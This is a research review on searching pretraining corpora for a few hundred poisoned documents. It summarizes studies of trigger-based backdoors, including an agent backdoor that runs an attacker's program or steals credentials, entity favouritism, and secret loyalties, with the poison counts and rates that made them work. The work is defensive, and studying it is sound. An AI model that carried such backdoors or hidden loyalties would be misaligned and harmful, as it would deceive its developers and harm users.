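# Finding a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus

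## What is being searched for, and in what

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that an AI model trained on it behaves in a way its developer does not intend. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are vulnerable because developers train them mostly on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to implant a simple hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer or outside auditor looking for such documents has to pick them out of billions.

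### Tokens, documents and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers count their training data in tokens and in documents, where a document is usually one web page, article, PDF or code file. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. During this stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and after each batch of predictions the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The text used for this stage is the pretraining corpus.

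*OPEN-1B* (2026), which sets out the complete training run of a small model, describes a common way to prepare documents for training. The developers join the documents end to end, with a separator between them, and cut the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. A poisoned document may therefore be split across two windows or share one with unrelated text. The document is still the natural unit for a search, because it usually has an address and a publisher that someone can look up.

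The stages after pretraining use less data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The second stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The third used 50 or 100 billion tokens, many from long documents, to extend the length of text the model can handle. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, starting with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, which in supervised fine-tuning are prompts with suitable answers. Next, in preference tuning, the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the training program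 rewards the good ones.

An attacker could target any of these stages. They can reach pretraining data through the open web. For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues point to the outside contractors who often supply the data, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less.

### From web crawl to corpus

Most web text in these corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of pages (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Filtering removes most of the archive before training. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots. They removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents, about 15%.

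Next they removed exact copies, which made up two thirds of the remaining documents, leaving 12.8 billion. They then used MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints of documents, to find near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and kept one document from each group. Finally, they cut long repeated passages from within the remaining documents. The finished web corpus held 9.7 billion documents, which a small classifier sorted by topic and scored for quality.

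All of these steps are meant to improve quality. The rules remove junk and may remove some crude poison, but none of them tests whether someone wrote a page to change a model's behaviour. Deduplication also removes evidence from the finished corpus that a text once appeared on hundreds of sites. That evidence would be weak anyway, because innocent text also repeats on a huge scale. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

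With code, academic PDFs and other sources added, the cleaned pool for Olmo 3 came to 9.31 trillion tokens in 9.97 billion documents. The team sampled a training mix from this pool of 5.93 trillion tokens in 3.87 billion documents, leaving out much of the web text and repeating material it valued. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, so each token of code appears there about three times on average. An exposure is one occasion on which the model trains on a poisoned example, so one poisoned file in a repeated source gives several. The larger Olmo 3 model stopped pretraining after 5.5 trillion tokens and did not train on the last 7% or so of its mix, so a poisoned document that appeared only there would have given no exposures. To explain what a finished model does, one should search the data it trained on, but there is also reason to search the whole pool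 to protect future models.

Other recent corpora are larger. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of about 30 trillion tokens in 29 billion documents, covering almost 200 languages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents. Documents in both average roughly 1,000 tokens, as in the Olmo 3 pool. Training runs from 2026 fall in the same range, with about 8.2 trillion tokens in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and 20.7 trillion in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026).

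An outside auditor can search the corpus behind Olmo 3, but for most models depends on the developer. *From Tokens To Agents* cautions that a company may release a model's weights and still keep its corpus private. According to *Essential-Web v1.0*, developers of open-weight models rarely disclose what their datasets contain, which makes auditing harder. However, developers do draw on shared public datasets. The OPEN-1B team took its text from three of them and relied largely on the filtering that their makers had already done, and the A.X K2 team took its English web text mainly from another, Nemotron-CC. Poison in such a dataset can reach several models at once, so one search of the dataset can benefit all of them.

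### Poisoned documents, backdoors and loyalties

A poisoned document is a training document that someone has planted or altered to make the trained model behave in a way its developer does not intend. The definition depends on that person's purpose, which readers often cannot tell from the document because a planted article can look like a sincere but mistaken one.

The behaviour researchers have studied most is the backdoor, which is implanted in a model and appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, often a fixed phrase. In the main experiments by Souly and colleagues, models wrote normal text until the trigger appeared and gibberish after it. Standard tests can easily miss a backdoor because testers do not know the trigger and are unlikely to type it by chance.

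Entity favouritism is a learned tendency to prefer, praise or serve one person, company, state or group over comparable ones. It needs no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measures it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two completions that are identical except for swapped names. Over 20 pairs, a score of 100% means the model always favours the attacker's entity, and 0% means it always favours the rival.

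Favouritism is harder to search for than gibberish because clean text contains so much of it. Oepen and colleagues sorted their corpus by genre and found that, in the larger European languages, persuasive writing, notably descriptions meant to sell something, tended to match or outnumber narrative writing such as news. A search for planted praise of a company therefore has to distinguish it from an enormous amount of ordinary advertising.

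A model has a secret loyalty when it has a hidden disposition to advance the interests of one person or organisation, its principal, while appearing to behave normally. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes this from an overt loyalty, such as a directive in a company's published description of how its model should behave, which the public and the market can at least react to. According to the essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an attacker who plants a backdoor fixes both the trigger and the response during training, whereas a model with a full secret loyalty has been given a goal and works out for itself which action would serve it in each situation.

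Some cases fall in between. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician was substituted.

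The same experiment gives a good reason to search training data for the source of a hidden loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger questioned the finished models, five standard techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour never exposed the loyalty unless the auditor already knew who the principal was, and even then the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning random samples of the training conversations looked. It picked out poisoned examples, though less precisely as the poison became more dilute. The most dilute set was still about 3% poison, a far higher share than a few hundred documents in a pretraining corpus, so the result supports searching the data but doesn't show that this method would work at that scale. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which considers how a small group could use secretly loyal AI to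 seize power, recommends that developers examine the training data and training code as well as the model.

### Blind scans and traces

Someone searching a corpus for poisoned documents may start with a suspicion or with nothing to go on. The methods and the chances of success differ so much between the two cases that they are best treated as separate tasks.

A blind scan looks for any poison at all, usually before training, while the developer can still easily drop a document. The searcher has no name, trigger or misbehaving model to work from, and so must judge every document in the corpus. The scan protects the model only if too little poison remains to implant the behaviour. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned multimodal data, warns that filtering also discards legitimate examples and can change the make-up of a corpus if it removes a larger share of some sources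 than of others. It adds that the removal of an item does not prove that its contributor had bad intent.

A trace starts from a behaviour that someone already suspects in a trained model and works back to the documents that caused it. Work on this predates the current concern with language models. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) describes poison forensics, a line of research that starts from an input a deployed model has misclassified and looks for the training examples responsible. *UTrace* (2024) presents such traceback as a complement to defences that remove malicious samples. Training-data attribution is the broader term for estimating which training examples caused a given output or behaviour.

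The tracer has a model to experiment on and often a name to search for. If the principal is unknown, the tracer can at least list candidates, since, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues, only so many states, companies and powerful individuals are plausible. Success is also easier to reach, because a handful of documents with a common origin may be enough to show what happened. But a trace can end with no culprit. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is a fair reason to begin a trace, but it does not establish that anyone planted anything, because a model can also acquire a preference from clean text or from post-training.

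### An example corpus

The running example is a corpus of 10 trillion tokens in 10 billion documents, close to the size of the Olmo 3 pool. Its poison count, the absolute number of poisoned documents, is 250, which Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a simple backdoor. Its poison rate, the share of the data that is poisoned, is one document in 40 million.

Recall is the share of all poisoned documents that a search finds. A search that finds 200 of the 250 has a recall of 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, so if the same search flagged 1,000 documents in total, its precision is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean documents that the search flags. In this example, it flags 800 of almost 10 billion clean documents, or about 8 in every 100 million.

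Spot checks are of little use at this concentration. To judge the quality of HPLT 3.0, speakers of 23 languages read random samples of 50 to 1,000 documents per language, 348 on average. A random sample of 348 documents from the example corpus would have about a 1 in 115,000 chance of containing any poisoned documents.

The searcher's task is easier in this example than in a real audit because the number of poisoned documents, 250, is known. Researchers who plant the poison themselves can measure recall exactly. An auditor who has found 40 poisoned documents in a real corpus can check how many of the other flagged documents were false alarms, but has no direct way to tell whether 10 more remain or 210.

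## How many documents a simple backdoor takes

Researchers used to describe a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled. Earlier pretraining experiments had used 0.1%, which would be about 10 million documents in the example corpus. If an attack's success depends on this share, an attacker has to plant more documents as corpora grow, and the searcher has more to find. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents instead, the searcher of a larger corpus has to find the same few among more clean ones. In October 2025 Souly and colleagues published what were then the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning, designed to test which of these is true.

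### 250 documents at every model size

The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb called the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight settings, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

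Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish as the target behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas many behaviours that are more harmful can only be measured after fine-tuning.

The team measured perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens have low predicted probabilities. For a text of *T* tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ), where *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t* given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The team had each model continue 300 clean excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text was noticeably degraded.

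With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes passed that mark easily, with increases above 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, reports that with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model began to respond to the trigger only about three quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity increase reached about 240. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to respond a little after the halfway point, and their increases reached 400 to 500. With 500 documents, perplexity climbed steeply in all four model sizes between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, and the overlapping curves are hard to tell apart.

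These curves also give a rough idea of the minimum number of documents. A model has trained on about 125 poisoned documents halfway through a run with 250, or a quarter of the way through a run with 500. The curves for the two largest models started to rise after about 100 to 125 documents in both cases, and the curve for the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. The threshold for the larger models is therefore probably not far above 100. In this setup, 250 documents worked reliably, but fewer might have worked too.

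### From a count to a rate

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each training set gives the poison rate:

- 13-billion-parameter model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% of tokens
- 600-million-parameter model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% of tokens

The poisoning rate fell by a factor of almost 22 between the smallest model and the largest, and the attack worked on both. The team also trained the 600-million-parameter model on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, and each time it began responding to the trigger after about the same number of poisoned documents. These runs are even better evidence because only the amount of text changed.

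If an attacker needed the same poisoning rate as in the 13-billion-parameter run, the example corpus of 10 trillion tokens would have to contain about 9,600 poisoned documents of this length. At the rate from the 600-million-parameter run, it would have to contain about 208,000. If the attack instead depends on the number of poisoned documents, someone searching the corpus would have to find just 250, which make up 0.0000042% of all tokens.

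### Other behaviours, other orders, more clean data

Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their follow-up tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and added a different backdoor that made it switch from English to German after the trigger. This change is more targeted than producing gibberish, because the output still has to make sense. The team varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, regardless of how much clean text appeared between those examples.

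The amount of clean text the model had trained on before the poison made little difference either. The team took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each only on poisoned examples. They kept the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, the same throughout. All three checkpoints learned the backdoor after about four batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is roughly 4,100 poisoned sequences, far more than 250.

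Part of that gap may come from putting so many poisoned examples in each batch. When the team put more in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and that a batch counts as one step however much poison is in it. They did not test this explanation further. The effect would rarely matter for poison scattered across a web corpus. The example corpus would fill 2.5 million batches of 4 million tokens each, so 250 documents at random positions would almost never share a batch.

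Training on clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. When the team continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps, the success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they had only three cases and did not draw a general rule. Since 1,700 steps is little more than 1% of Pythia's full training run, the test does not show what happens to a backdoor that a model learns early in pretraining and never sees again. The main experiment does not show this either, because it included poisoned documents until the end of training.

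The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

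"Near-constant" is a fair description of these results. The team fitted the success rate using a program that searches for simple formulas, and in fine-tuning the number of poisoned examples required grew roughly as log log *n* for a dataset of size *n*. By the Llama formula, going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the number needed for any given success rate by about three. The Pythia formula did not depend on dataset size. The team warns that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so these are poor predictors far outside it.

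Other training choices mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Lowering GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success from 20 to 90. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

### Why more clean text need not help

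One explanation Souly and colleagues offer is that larger models learn more from each example. A larger model usually trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer poisoned examples, so the two effects could roughly cancel out. This can't fully explain the result, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed about the same when the model's size was fixed and only the clean data grew.

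A second explanation is that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn what the trigger means. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, but they were written by a model instructed to answer in German, in response to requests that all mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number lists from requests that didn't mention Michael, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included that name, and never when it didn't.

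They explain this with a simple regression in which the tendency to answer in German is *a* × (the task is number lists) + *b* × (the prompt mentions Michael). Both conditions always hold in the poisoned examples, so training on them only establishes that *a* + *b* = 1. The model can put all the weight on the task, in which case mentioning Michael in an ordinary question has no effect. Clean examples have the task without the name or the German influence, so they push *a* to 0 and leave *b* at 1, which means the name alone triggers the behaviour.

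Clean data had this effect when it closely resembled the poisoned examples. Unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary. In a similar experiment with another model, 600 poisoned examples in a large clean set produced the planted behaviour 77% of the time, while 100 in a set of the same size produced it 8% of the time. Training a model on a batch of suspicious documents alone is therefore a poor test of whether they are harmful, because they may only work in combination with the rest of the corpus.

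Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, mathematically analyse a very small classifier. An attacker controls a fraction π of one class of the training data and adds a trigger of strength α. If the classifier can only weigh the features it was given, the attack's success depends on πα², so the required trigger strength grows as π^(−1/2) as the poison becomes rarer. If the classifier can learn new features, as modern neural networks do, training can produce a dedicated detector for the trigger. Success then depends on πα⁴, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger would then have to be about 3 times as strong, compared with 10 times when the features are fixed.

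This makes the weak influence of the poisoning rate less surprising, but the theory still predicts some influence. The rate fell 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models, so the theory predicts that the largest would need a trigger about twice as strong. They used the same trigger throughout and saw no loss in the backdoor's effectiveness. A rare phrase may be a stronger trigger than even the largest model needs, or the theory may not apply to language models, since Seddik and Seddik tested it on synthetic data and small image collections.

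Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, find that a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poison rate, approximately as a power law. Clean-text perplexity measures general quality, not whether a backdoor works, and they used higher poison rates than backdoor studies do.

### The number depends on the behaviour

Several other groups have since varied the number of poisoned examples in fine-tuning, which takes much less compute than pretraining. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a sharp threshold at about 50 poisoned examples for a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. The threshold hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

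Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples for the backdoor in *SilentCall*. It made an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, add a command that stole the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. Across 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. They found no steady trend with the poison rate.

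The threshold for a working backdoor can be blurred. Near it, training on the same data with four different random seeds gave success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the models with a working backdoor also ran the malicious command fairly often without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

Larger models can take fewer poisoned examples to backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers train on top of an existing model. It reports that a reliable backdoor takes about 23 poisoned examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion.

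The clearest challenge to the count rule comes from a behaviour without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to favour a particular person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their count. The two datasets differ only twofold in size, but the result fits the explanation above that clean examples directly counteract poisoned ones when no trigger sets them apart.

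### A backdoor that survives post-training

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish models straight after pretraining, but the models people use have also gone through post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor through both stages. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when the trigger appeared.

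They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that could appear in a user's own request. For each test prompt, the agent had 32 attempts, and the team counted a success if at least one of them contained the malicious command. With the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, the average success rates after post-training were:

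| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so this comparison shows that larger models were more vulnerable, but not whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. The measure also favors the attacker. In a single attempt, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command about 51% of the time with the file-path trigger and 1.8% of the time with the rare string. Agents trained without poison never ran it.

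Hu and colleagues report that 50,000 of their poisoned documents made up 0.01% of the corpus. That is about 200 tokens per document, and about 500,000 documents at the full 0.1% rate. They also trained single models with far fewer documents to see how few would be enough. The table below lists these runs, and success again means at least one hit in 32 attempts after post-training.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Trigger | Success rate |
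|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | both, in separate runs | 0.0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | both, in separate runs | 0.0% |
| 250 | 4 billion | 100 billion | file path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | file path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | file path | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | 1.4% |
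| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | 0.8% |

The 1.4% for 2,500 documents is the most striking figure because the poison rate was only 0.0005%. It amounts to 14 of 1,000 prompts, and about one malicious command in every 1,400 attempts. The same tasks without the trigger produced none, so the backdoor was probably real but very weak. The attack succeeded slightly less often on the same model with 20 times as many poisoned documents, which the team attributes to the noise of single runs.

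These runs do not support a constant document count for this backdoor. If 50,000 poisoned documents had a fixed effect, the three models that received them should have had similar success rates, but the rates ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%. A constant poison rate does not explain the results either, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model had a much higher success rate than the smallest model despite a lower poison rate. Its success rate was even higher than those of all three models of its size trained at a 0.1% poison rate. With one seed per setting and so much variation, the runs can't rule out a threshold that stays the same across corpus sizes, but they suggest that any such threshold is well above 250 documents for this kind of behaviour.

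Comparing the two studies by number of documents is also slightly unfair to Hu and colleagues, because their documents were shorter. Their 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, so it would take roughly 2,100 documents of that length to match the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250. But even with a similar amount of poisoned text, the agent backdoor barely worked, while the gibberish backdoor had worked at every model size.

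Post-training is one possible reason, but its effect varies. Souly and colleagues ran a small test in which they trained their language-switching models on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers. The backdoor's success rate fell close to zero in Pythia, while 50 to 100 examples greatly reduced it in GPT-3.5 Turbo without eliminating it. These examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer unaware of the backdoor could do only by luck. Hu and colleagues' post-training did not target the backdoor. At the full poison rate, the backdoor became much more visible during supervised fine-tuning, when the models learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands.

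### From 260 billion tokens to 10 trillion

The example corpus is 38 times the size of the largest training set in the original study. Setting its number of poisoned documents at 250 therefore assumes that a pattern seen between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens continues well beyond that range. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend holds for larger models, or whether it applies to more complex behaviours.

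A model trained on the whole example corpus would also see more text for its size. Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs from scratch used between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, while a 13-billion-parameter model trained on this corpus would see about 770. Larger models seem to learn a backdoor from fewer examples, which would lower the number of poisoned documents needed. But a longer run also puts more clean text between poisoned documents, which might raise that number if the backdoor fades in between. The effect of these gaps was too small to notice in Souly and colleagues' experiments, where the average gap in the largest run was about 1 billion tokens. With 250 documents in 10 trillion tokens, it would be 40 billion.

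Real training also has stages that these experiments left out. Hu and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well poison from pretraining survives midtraining, when developers switch to a smaller set of selected text. If the developer repeats the source that contains the poison, fewer distinct documents might be enough. In all of these pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so the 250 documents are those that remain after filtering. An attacker might have to publish many more for 250 to pass the filters.

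For a blind scan, 250 documents is still a sensible number to plan for, because it is close to the hardest case anyone has demonstrated in pretraining. If a backdoor needs 10,000 documents at this scale, the searcher has more chances to find one of them. The 250 figure is much less useful for declaring a corpus safe. In tests, 100 poisoned documents failed to install a backdoor, but those tests covered one trigger, one behaviour and models of up to 13 billion parameters. A developer who has cut the poison to 100 documents therefore can't assume that a larger model would be unaffected.

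## How many documents it takes to make a model favour an entity

The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted trained models to give one fixed response to one fixed phrase. Making a model favour a company is a different task. A trained model already tends to rank well-known companies and countries because its training data contains so much text about them. An attacker has to change that ranking however users phrase their questions. Researchers have tested this in pretraining less often than backdoors, and on smaller models.

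### The 0.1% experiments

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether poison from pretraining survives post-training. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and planted four behaviours in separate runs. Three were backdoors. The fourth, which they called belief manipulation, had no trigger and could affect any user who asked about the targeted topic.

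The team chose 50 pairs of competing brands, such as Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and randomly picked one brand in each pair for the models to favour. They added 50 factual comparisons and always favoured the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. For each pair they wrote 50 questions. They trained the models on 40 of these, with answers that favoured the chosen option, and kept 10 for testing. After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the poisoned models favoured the chosen option more often than clean models did, for both brands and facts.

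Poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens in these runs, which was enough to shift preferences but may be far more than necessary. The team tested smaller shares only for a gibberish backdoor, which still worked at 0.001%. If the 100 pairs shared the poison equally, each pair received about 1 million tokens, or tens of thousands of short dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a pretraining corpus through Wikipedia alone. An attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia by an earlier estimate, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data behind the OLMo models of the time. It now makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, so an attacker who wanted to poison 0.1% today would have to use the wider web.

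### Three pairs of rival companies

Graf and colleagues studied that wider route in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They reused three of the earlier pairs and tried to make models favour Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company, each for a different reason, such as safety or cost. They used 40 as poison, repeating them as often as the poison rate required, and kept the other 20 for testing.

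They pretrained models of five sizes from scratch on web text from Dolma 3, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model received poison for one pair of companies, making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of its training tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples. Clean models favoured the chosen company in 51% to 57% of comparisons. The table lists how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, averaged over the three pairs, before and after fine-tuning.

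| Model size | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the highest rate added about 20 points at every model size, so the models favoured the entity in 72% to 74% of comparisons. At the lowest rate, the effect grew with model size, from 3.0 points to 11.2.

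Fine-tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison increased the shift remaining after fine-tuning only from 2.3 points to 2.6. Differences this small may be noise, since each score comes from only 20 test questions per pair of companies.

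These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters after two stages of post-training. The two studies used different post-training data and different poison, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as chats in the formats of five existing assistants. Neither study shows how much favouritism would remain in a frontier model, which goes through far more post-training than either team used.

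The format of the poison also mattered after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues wrote it as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, as text with "Q" and "A" labels, and as plain text with no labels. All three worked about equally well at first. After fine-tuning, the labelled versions still shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 2.6 and 2.2 points, but the plain version, which is the hardest to tell from an ordinary comment, had no measurable effect.

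### From poison rates to exposures

Someone searching for this poison needs a number of documents, and the study gives only rates. It contains enough detail for a rough conversion, which Graf and colleagues did not make themselves:

exposures ≈ poison rate × 40 × number of parameters / tokens per poisoned example

The paper's question-and-answer pairs averaged 37.5 words, and the nine examples it prints are 34 to 45 words long. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, the average pair is about 50 tokens. The 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 2.6 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% means about 260,000 poisoned tokens, or 5,200 exposures. For the 709-million-parameter model, a rate of 0.001% gives about 5,700 exposures.

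Those two models had similar numbers of exposures at rates that differed tenfold, and their shifts were similar too. The published results contain four such matches:

| Exposures | Smaller model, higher rate | Larger model, a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,200 and 5,700 | 65 million: 9.5 points | 709 million: 11.1 points |
| 12,000 and 10,400 | 150 million: 16.0 points | 1.3 billion: 11.2 points |
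| 52,000 and 56,700 | 65 million: 18.6 points | 709 million: 17.6 points |
| 120,000 and 104,000 | 150 million: 20.1 points | 1.3 billion: 18.7 points |

Before fine-tuning, the effect therefore seems to depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on the poisoning rate. The shift at a rate of 0.001% nearly quadrupled across model sizes, but it would have stayed the same if only the rate mattered.

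But the evidence is weak. The bottom two rows are little help because the effect had almost levelled off by then, and of the other two, one fits the count explanation and one does not. Model size, clean text and exposures also rose together, because the team always trained on 40 tokens per parameter. Faster learning in larger models could therefore hide any dilution by clean text. Separating the effects of model size and clean text would require keeping the model size fixed and varying the clean text, as Souly and colleagues did for gibberish. In fine-tuning experiments by Draganov and colleagues, favouritism depended on the share of poison, which is another reason for doubt. An error in the token estimate matters less, because if examples averaged 40 or 60 tokens, every count would change by the same factor and the matches would remain.

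The count also matters far more in a real corpus. If about 5,000 exposures still produced a ten-point shift with 10 trillion tokens of training text, the searcher would be looking for roughly 20 times as many items as in the 250-document case. If the shift instead required 0.001% of the tokens to be poisoned, the corpus would have to contain 100 million poisoned tokens, or 2 million examples of this length. Both figures are long extrapolations, because the largest of these training runs used 52 billion tokens.

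Each model trained on only 40 distinct texts, so the 5,200 exposures were about 130 repeats of each. Together, the 5,200 examples contain less text than Souly and colleagues' 250 much longer documents. An attacker who put many statements in each long document might therefore need only a few hundred documents, but nobody has tested whether a preference planted this way is as strong.

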